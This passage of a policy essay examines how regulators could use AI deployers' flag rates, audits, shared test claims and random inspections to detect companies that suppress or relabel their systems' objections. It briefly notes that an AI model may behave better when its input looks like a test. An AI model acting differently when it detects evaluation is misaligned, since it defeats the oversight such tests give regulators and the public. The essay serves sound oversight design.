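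The ACLU said Daly's report had only reinforced its concerns. According to Connecticut DESPP's *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data* (2024), the police's own review referred nine officers for investigation, in addition to the seven Daly had named. Even so, most of the evidence points to careless records. A mismatch between two databases is good evidence that one is wrong, but weak evidence that somebody lied.

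AI deployers could falsify their records in similar ways. Like the trooper with his verbal warnings, an insurer could file an event under the wrong heading. It could, for example, record its system's objection to an improper denial as a missing document. If the regulator's definition excludes missing documents, the count would omit the objection.

An insurer could also inflate its task count by having its AI sort newsletters and recording each as a routine task. For deployer A, sorting 145,000 newsletters would cut the unadjusted flag rate from 0.87% to 0.36% and bring the standardised ratio down to 1. This takes 19 times as many tasks as relabelling, but all the newsletters would be real. A regulator can largely prevent this by counting only claims that customers have filed.

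### How inspection limits reward manipulation

A company that manipulates its rate will raise or lower it depending on which rates attract attention. Suppose five insurers have equally difficult claims. Alder has switched off most of its safeguards, and Birch gives improper instructions. Both are willing to manipulate their figures, while the other three are honest. The regulator could announce that it will inspect insurers with more than 15 flags per 1,000 claims, insurers with fewer than 5, or both groups.

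| Insurer | Before the announcement | Only high rates inspected | Only low rates inspected | Both inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Honest, with very clear instructions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Honest, typical | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Honest, very cautious | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Birch | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

If the regulator inspects only insurers with high rates, Alder avoids inspection without doing anything, and Birch avoids it by relabeling a quarter of its flags. Only the cautious insurer is inspected, which gives it a reason to send fewer doubtful claims to human reviewers.

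If the regulator inspects only low rates, Alder can avoid inspection by sending three more claims in every 1,000 to a person who approves them without reading them. The regulator then inspects the insurer with clear instructions, which will be tempted to add trivial flags of its own, much as banks file defensive reports. An insurer could also escalate almost everything to look careful, which would leave its staff little time for the claims that need them.

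Inspecting the insurers with the highest and lowest rates produces the worst result in this example. The regulator visits two honest insurers and neither of the dishonest ones, so it would do better to choose at random.

The honest insurers may soon move their rates just inside the limits too. If they do, the five rates become 5, 5, 10, 15 and 15, and their standard deviation falls from 7.2 to 4.5. A regulator that sets its limits by the spread among companies would then narrow those limits, and everyone would have to move closer to the average. Bevan and Hood feared a similar process in the NHS, in which honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming too.

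The example assumes that insurers know the limits exactly. Bevan and Hood suggest making monitoring less predictable, as with speed cameras. Drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on or what speed will trigger it. A regulator could publish its method in advance and the exact limits only afterwards. Bevan and Hood also discuss Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988, but they think he would have kept his patients' deaths below the limit if he had known about it.

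### Checking for manipulation

A sudden change in a deployer's rates when the regulator announces a measure is one warning sign. The regulator should ask for logs from before the announcement as well as after it, so that it can compare them. The change may have another cause, though. Canadian hospitals' palliative coding rose sharply after the country began publishing mortality ratios, but national coding guidelines changed at around the same time. This check also misses deployers that have manipulated their records from the start.

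Figures that cluster just inside a limit are another sign of manipulation. When inspectors plotted ambulance response times, honest trusts' figures declined fairly smoothly after six minutes, while others had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. A regulator couldn't recognise such a pattern in the annual flag rates of only 20 insurers, but it could look at individual claims. If insurers must answer every escalation within 24 hours, and Birch's log shows 300 answers in the last hour before the deadline and 2 in the hour after, Birch may have altered the times. Its staff may also have rushed to meet the deadline, as emergency departments sometimes did. Checking for clustering also won't reveal a company that aims for the middle of the range.

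The regulator can also watch the reasons for flags. Suppose Birch's objections fall from 40 a quarter to 10, while flags for missing documents rise from 100 to 130. The total hasn't changed, but Birch may have moved 30 objections to a less serious category. Or it may have stopped giving improper instructions in the same quarter that a change to its claims form led to more missing documents. Someone needs to read a sample of the missing-document flags to find out.

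Comparing a deployer's reports with its developer's logs is like checking troopers' records against court records. The comparison will produce false suspicions unless both sets of records count the same things. Connecticut's police are adding ticket numbers to their system, and AI companies could use the same claim number in both logs. The check can't find work that the deployer has moved to another vendor's system, and it offers little protection when the developer and the deployer are the same company.

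Customers are a more independent source. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember, though probably not enough to explain the gap. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so some of the improvement was probably real. For insurers, the regulator could compare flags with complaints, lawsuits and denials that courts overturn. This evidence may come a year or more after the claim, and it would miss customers who never realise the insurer has underpaid them.

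In an audit of coding, reviewers check for relabelling by labelling a random sample of tasks again without seeing the deployer's labels. If deployer A relabelled 7,632 routine tasks as high-risk, it would have 17,632 tasks marked high-risk, 43% of them wrongly, and a sample of 50 of these would contain about 22 errors. If A instead hid its high-risk tasks among the routine ones, a sample of 50 would contain only about 4 errors, which would be easier to mistake for ordinary carelessness.

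An audit can show that labels are wrong without showing why. Auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 NHS trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only 3. Audits of labels also can't find tasks that the deployer never logged. Employees may know about those tasks. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from staff.

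### Manipulation, improvement or a model update

When a ratio changes, the regulator should first look at the recorded and expected numbers separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) did this for an English trust whose ratio had jumped from 99 to 118 in a year. Most of the increase came from one of its two hospitals. Deaths there were stable, but expected deaths had been below average for ten months in a row. The patients were about as old as before and stayed slightly longer, so they probably weren't healthier, but staff had started to record fewer illnesses per patient.

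No hospital would lower its expected deaths on purpose, since the fall made the trust look dangerous. A hospital that exaggerated its patients' illnesses would produce the opposite pattern, with expected deaths rising while actual deaths stayed stable. A change in expected deaths is therefore a reason for the regulator to check the records, but it doesn't show whether anyone meant to mislead.

Real improvement should also appear in figures that don't depend on coding. According to Jacques and colleagues, admissions in England rose by 8% and deaths fell by 5% between 2005 and 2010, so deaths per admission fell by about 12%. About half of the SHMI's fall over this period was therefore visible without any adjustment, although part of that may be because hospitals admitted more people with minor complaints.

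The table applies this reasoning to an AI deployer whose ratio has fallen from high to normal. Its entries are inferences that nobody appears to have tested on real deployers.

| | Relabelled tasks | Suppressed flags | Better conduct | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flags | No change | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Expected flags | More | No change | No change | No change at first |
| Complaints and overturned denials | No change | No change or more | Fewer | Usually no change |
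| Other companies using the same model | No change | No change | No change | Fewer flags from the same date |
| Flags on test claims with known problems | No change | Fewer | No change | Possibly fewer |

Suppressed flags and better conduct look the same in the flag counts, and test claims are the best way to distinguish them. When the regulator tests Birch's system with an improper instruction, the system should object if Birch has only stopped giving such instructions, but it won't if Birch has suppressed the objections.

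A deployer could also change its settings on the day of a model update and blame the developer for the result. A regulator could help detect this by comparing the deployer with the developer's other customers. If the other customers' flags fell by 20% after the update and Birch's fell by 70%, the update probably explains only a small part of Birch's change, and the regulator should ask Birch what it changed that day.

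## What a regulator can do with an unusual rate

Most deployers that a regulator singles out for an unusual flag rate will probably have done nothing wrong. The regulator should therefore start with steps that place little burden on them, and go further only as the evidence gets stronger.

### From a first letter to a fine

| Step | When to take it | Evidence it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data | The rate is outside the limits | Corrected counts and the dates of updates and changed settings |
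| Ask the deployer to explain | The corrected rate is still unusual | A written explanation, the system's instructions and its thresholds |
| Read a sample of cases | Documents alone can't confirm the explanation | The share of flagged and unflagged cases with real problems |
| Run common test cases | The sample suggests that the system misses problems | How the system handles work that its peers' systems also received |
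| Inspect | The cases or tests point to a possible breach | Emails, original logs and interviews with staff |
| Impose a sanction | The regulator can prove a particular breach | Who did what, when, and which duty it violated |

A first letter also gives a dishonest deployer a chance to alter or delete its records, so the letter should order it to keep them. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of certain systems to keep logs for at least six months. If Alder keeps its logs for only six months and reports its yearly flag rate on 1 March, it may already have deleted the logs for the first eight months of the year the report covers.

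Many cases should end at the first two steps. Alder's 2 flags per 1,000 claims might leave out every hand-over that a fixed rule triggered. If adding those raises the rate to 9, and its peers average 10, Alder's rate is no longer unusual. Or Alder may reply that it mostly insures phones, which the regulator can check from the claims. A reply such as "our instructions are very clear" is harder to check, because the regulator would have to read the instructions and a sample of claims, including some that the system did not flag.

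Inspectors should look for records that a company can't easily create just for an inspection. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with authority to decide, a rule for when that person steps in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. At Alder, such a record might show that the reviewer approved 900 claims in one afternoon.

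A sanction needs proof of a particular breach. Suppose the law requires a person to review denials, and inspectors find an email in which Alder's claims director orders staff to switch off hand-overs for storm damage. The logs show that the system then denied 412 storm claims that nobody read. The email and the 412 claims prove the breach. Inspectors found them because Alder's flag rate was low, but Alder would be just as guilty with an average rate.

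The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives a similar range of steps to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly. The office can start with a simple request for information, which a company may ignore but may not answer misleadingly. It can also formally demand information, inspect premises, copy records and question staff. Before it rules against a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, such as restoring a safeguard, and the office can make them binding and end the case. If the office has no grounds to rule against the company, it must close the case with a formal decision, which the company can show to its customers.

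### Giving every system the same test cases

A regulator can avoid differences in case-mix by giving every deployer's system the same work. For insurers, the regulator writes a set of test claims with known right answers. Each insurer runs them through its own system, using the same model version, instructions and thresholds it uses for real customers. Because the claims are identical, any difference in flags must come from the system, its settings or chance. The regulator doesn't have to calculate how many flags to expect from each insurer or trust anyone's labels for easy and difficult work.

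In this invented example, the regulator sends out 3,200 test claims.

| Test claims | Flagged at Alder | Flagged at Birch | Average at other insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a forged invoice | 12 | 81 | 78 |
| 100 with an order to ignore the engineer's report | 3 | 64 | 60 |
| 3,000 ordinary claims | 3 | 54 | 15 |

Easy claims can't fully explain Alder's low rate, because its system missed 88 forged invoices while most competitors' systems missed about 22. Birch's system catches about as many problems as the others but stops more than three times as often on ordinary claims, flagging 1.8% of them. Caution could therefore account for nearly all of Birch's real flag rate of 2%.

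Tests like these also provide estimates of s and f, the chances that a system flags a wrongful task and an innocent one. The regulator can use them to try to calculate π, the share of tasks that involve wrongdoing. For Birch this is (0.020 − 0.018) / (0.64 − 0.018), or about 0.3%. But the estimate of f is subject to chance, and the true value could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.3%, so π could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Birch's real claims will also differ from the test claims. The tests are much better for comparing systems than for measuring how much misconduct a company commits.

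A deployer that recognises a test can cheat. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and use their full pollution controls only during those tests. An insurer could do the same if all the test claims arrived on one day with unfamiliar policy numbers. The AI model may also behave better when its input looks like a test, even if nobody instructed it to. To make tests harder to recognise, a regulator could alter old claims and submit them through the usual channels, like a mystery shopper. It would need legal authority for this and a way to return any money the insurer paid.

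Test cases also cover only the situations their writers thought of. Tests based on storm claims don't show how a system handles a disputed injury. If the regulator uses the same claims every year, vendors will tune their systems to pass.

Even when two companies handle identical claims, their flag rates are hard to compare if their systems have different permissions. Suppose Birch's system can pay a claim by itself, while Alder's only drafts a recommendation that an adjuster must approve. Stopping at a doubtful invoice is more important for Birch's system, because a person will review Alder's recommendation anyway. The regulator should therefore record both whether the AI flagged a problem and whether anyone at the company would have caught it.

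Finally, a system may behave differently with real users. A claims system that passes every test may face much pushier staff a month later. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an AI agent that Anthropic set up to run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act wrongly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use.

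### Choosing 20 inspections among 200 deployers

Suppose again that a regulator oversees 200 deployers, 10 of them misbehaving, and can carry out 20 inspections a year. This time its screen, which picks the deployers with the most unusual rates, catches 5 of the 10.

| | Misbehaving | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by the screen | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Not picked | 5 | 175 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

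Inspecting 20 companies at random would catch one wrongdoer on average, while inspecting 20 that the screen picks would catch five, so the screen is well worth using. However, three quarters of the companies it picks are not misbehaving, and it misses half of the wrongdoers. An ordinary rate lowers the chance that a company is misbehaving only from 5% to 2.8%, so deployers should not advertise one as proof of good conduct.

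Letters and samples of cases cost less than inspections and can improve these odds before anyone visits. Suppose they clear 10 of the 15 innocent companies but wrongly clear 1 of the 5 wrongdoers. The regulator then has 9 companies to inspect, 4 of which are misbehaving. It misses one wrongdoer but saves 11 inspections, which it can use on companies lower down the list or on ones that customers have complained about.

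This calculation assumes that the regulator knows how many deployers are misbehaving. In practice it would know only what its inspectors found. If they found that 5 of 20 deployers were misbehaving, the regulator couldn't tell whether the screen had worked well or whether a quarter of all deployers were misbehaving.

### Why some inspections should stay random

Random inspections would show whether the screen works, but they find few wrongdoers. If the regulator in the example inspected 15 of the screen's 20 picks and 5 other companies at random, it would catch 3.9 wrongdoers a year on average instead of 5.

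Five random inspections are too few to learn much in one year. Over four years, inspectors would make 60 targeted visits and 20 random ones. If they found misconduct in a quarter of the targeted visits and none of the random ones, as many as 14% of the other companies could still have misconduct, but the screen would almost certainly be better than chance at finding it. The hospital inspections in England allowed a stronger test because inspectors eventually visited every trust, whatever its risk score.

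Random visits also deter companies that know how to keep their rates ordinary. Without them, such a company would be inspected only if someone complained. With five random visits a year, its chance of being visited is 2.7% a year, or about 13% over five years. That may be enough to deter it if the fine is large, but probably not if the fine is small.

Another danger is that, if the regulator improves its screen using only the results of targeted inspections, it will get better at finding the kinds of wrongdoing it already looks for and learn nothing about other kinds. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, raises a related concern about US agencies that use AI in enforcement. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has been testing automated ways to choose which facilities to inspect. He recommends that agencies audit such pilots honestly and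 be willing to retire systems that don't work.

Random inspections may be harder to defend legally. Under the European Union's July amendment, the AI Office needs a judge's permission for on-site inspections where national law requires it. The judge must check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the office suspects a breach. If the office chose the company by lot, it would have no grounds for suspicion to give. But the judge is not allowed to question whether the inspection is necessary, so a lottery with published rules might be acceptable. A regulator that wants random inspections would be safer with a law that expressly allows them.

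### What the law allows in late 2026

No law in the EU or the United States appears to require deployers to report flag rates. Some laws require a count without a denominator, and others require reports of serious incidents.

| Law | When it applies | Whom it binds | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Logs and incidents, no flag rates |
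| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally since 2 August 2026 | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | Incidents |
| California chatbot law | Yearly reports from 1 July 2027 | Companies that offer companion chatbots | A count of crisis referrals |
| Oregon and Washington chatbot laws | 1 January 2027 | Companies that offer companion chatbots | A count of crisis referrals |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it | Developers and deployers | Company records, no routine reports of rates or incidents |
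| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Both signed in 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models | Incidents |
| US bank and insurance examinations | Already in force | Banks and insurers | Whatever examiners ask for |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs they control. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the developer and then the authorities. They must also cooperate with regulators, who could probably calculate a flag rate from the logs. Article 26 requires yearly reports only for systems that identify people from biometric data after the event, for example in recorded video.

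The July amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance, but not settling claims for damaged roofs or phones, so Article 26 probably would not cover Alder's and Birch's systems.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, developers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers must report directly if they can't reach the developer. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the rules on which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the duty probably has little practical effect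 yet.

An incident is very different from a flag. The definition of an incident in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an AI system refuses an order to deny sick customers' claims and the insurer backs down, there is a flag but no incident. A company that has stopped its system from raising flags may also report no incidents until someone gets hurt.

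Under the same text, a developer (the Act's term is "provider") includes anyone who has a system built and puts it into service under their own name. An insurer that commissions its own claims system may therefore have a developer's duties as well as a deployer's.

California's chatbot law, set out in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), collects only a count of crisis referrals, but earlier versions would have been more useful. One version, described by the California Legislature, would have counted the conversations in which the system detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. If the law had required counts of both detections and referrals, readers could have calculated what share of detected cases led to a referral. Another version, summarised by the California State Assembly, would have required regular outside audits.

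Colorado's law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers and deployers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. People can ask for a human to review an adverse decision. Deployers don't have to report how often reviewers overturn the AI, but a regulator that obtained this figure could use it to check the deployers' flags. The attorney general enforces the law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law replaced a stricter one that required risk assessments and notices to the attorney general. A legal challenge by xAI could delay the new law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused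 on Transparency* (2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind developers rather than ordinary deployers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, SB 53 required incident reports within 15 days and the RAISE Act within 72 hours. Both laws require quarterly summaries of how developers use their models internally, but neither provides for independent checks. Developers often give their own staff models that comply with any request, so an AI company's internal flag rate could be close to zero for reasons that are lawful and well known to its engineers.

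Congress could replace much of this. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws.

**Banks and insurers.** Bank and insurance supervisors can probably obtain flag rates already. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs, and the Bank Service Company Act lets them examine services that outside firms perform for banks, which can include AI vendors' work. State insurance examiners have broad access to insurers' books and records. Under the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, which many states have adopted, insurers should expect questions about how they govern and test their systems. None of this requires routine reports of flag rates, but it would be ordinary for an examiner to ask Birch for its number of claims and escalations. The bank examiners' rule against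 criticising a low number of reports by itself would be a good model for interpreting the answer.

In the EU, financial institutions meet the AI Act's basic monitoring duty by complying with the financial rules on internal governance, and they keep AI logs with their other financial records. These institutions may therefore keep logs for different periods and in different forms from other deployers, which would make their flags harder to compare.

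### Publishing rates or keeping them confidential

US states differ in how they plan to publish chatbot figures. California will collect companies' counts and post them on one site. Companies in Oregon and Washington will publish their own, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. An earlier Oregon draft, described by the Oregon Legislature, would have sent the counts to the state health authority for a published summary. The final version puts each company's report on its own website, so anyone comparing 50 companies will have to find 50 pages, and the companies may not all have counted in the same way.

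Publishing the rates lets outsiders notice what a regulator has overlooked or ignored, as Pfefferkorn did with Amazon's child abuse reports. But a newspaper that ranked insurers by flag rate would encourage them to send fewer claims to humans, much as published death rates seem to have led some surgeons to avoid very sick patients.

A regulator would do better to keep each company's rate confidential at first, and to publish industry totals, its method and any proven breaches. The AI Office must publish its decisions with the companies' names and any penalties, so the public learns about findings rather than suspicions. Karanicolas thinks agencies should withhold information about enforcement only if disclosure would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm would outweigh the public interest. By that standard, a regulator should at least let independent researchers see the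 rates, because otherwise nobody could check whether it was investigating the right companies.

Reading sample cases intrudes on privacy more than collecting rates does. California and Oregon forbid personal information in the yearly reports, and a count of referrals usually reveals nothing about anyone. But if the operator of a chatbot for a school with 300 pupils reports one crisis referral, classmates may guess who it was. To judge whether referrals were justified, however, someone has to read conversations in which people discuss suicide. A regulator could limit the intrusion by reading a small random sample on the company's own computers, with names removed. People might still confide less in a chatbot if they knew an official could read what they wrote.

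Companies also have legitimate secrets. If Birch's exact threshold for suspicious invoices became public, fraudsters would learn how to stay below it. But secrecy can make a comparison unfair to the company under suspicion. To challenge its standardised ratio, Alder would need its competitors' flag rates for each type of claim, which they consider confidential. The AI Office must negotiate what a company can see in its file, weighing that company's right to a defence against other companies' business secrets. Averages can hide each competitor's rates in a group of 50 but not in a group of 3. Shared test cases avoid much of this problem because Alder can dispute its own results without seeing anyone else's.

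### Small deployers

Reporting costs a small company more per claim. If it takes $20,000 of staff time a year to count and sort flags, an insurer with a million claims pays 2 cents a claim and one with 2,000 claims pays $10. Small companies also get less from reporting, because their rates depend heavily on chance.

They may fail for innocent reasons too. The IAPP reports that most mid-sized companies have rules on how long to keep records, but often can't prove that those rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A regulator should offer help with such a gap before treating it as concealment. Where the Act sets a maximum fine both as a fixed sum and as a percentage of turnover, the EU's July amendment applies the lower one to companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized.

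A regulator could excuse deployers with fewer than, say, 100 expected flags a year from reporting but still require them to keep logs. It could also include them in random inspections and give them a short set of test cases. Without those checks, a dishonest company could escape attention by splitting its business into several small ones.

### A standard form, or no data at all

If regulators do collect flag rates, a standard form would prevent many of the errors that have spoiled other comparisons. The EU has drafted one for incidents, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) invited comments on it along with draft guidance. The form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a reference number for each incident and separate boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports, so a regulator wouldn't mistake one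 incident and three updates for four incidents. It also separates the date of the incident from the date it was detected, so a company that starts looking harder in June won't appear to have had more incidents that month.

A form for flags would need the number of tasks of each type and how many of each were flagged. It should separate flags by subject, and separate those raised by the model from those triggered by a fixed rule. It would also need the model version, the date of every change to the settings, and the number of flags that came from the deployer's own tests. The form could usefully borrow a sentence from the EU's rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which state, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

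A form can also keep bad categories in use for years, as the "Generative AI" checkbox did for child abuse reports. AI systems change quickly, and a form designed for chatbots may make little sense for a team of agents that pass work to one another. The regulator should expect to revise the form often, even though each revision makes it harder to compare years.

There is also a serious case against collecting flag rates at all. Nobody has shown that they identify misbehaving deployers, and even after decades of work, hospital death rates were a disappointing guide to bad hospitals. Collecting flag rates could make AI systems less safe, because a company might try to avoid an investigation by telling a cautious system to ask fewer questions. The regulator could spend the same money on test cases, random inspections and complaints, none of which rely on companies to count their own flags.

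The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of incident reports. Flags could give an earlier warning, because a system can flag a problem before anyone gets hurt. Test cases can show that Alder's system can flag problems, but not whether it raised 300 flags last month and a manager overruled each one. The logs might show that, and many companies already have them.

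The objections are strong enough to rule out a permanent public ranking, but not a confidential trial. The insurance regulators in one state could collect flag counts for two or three years, promise not to penalise anyone for a rate alone, and inspect some insurers with unusual rates and some chosen at random. The rule that starts the trial should also make it expire automatically. If inspectors found no more misconduct at the insurers with unusual rates than at those chosen at random, the state would have little reason to keep collecting the figures.
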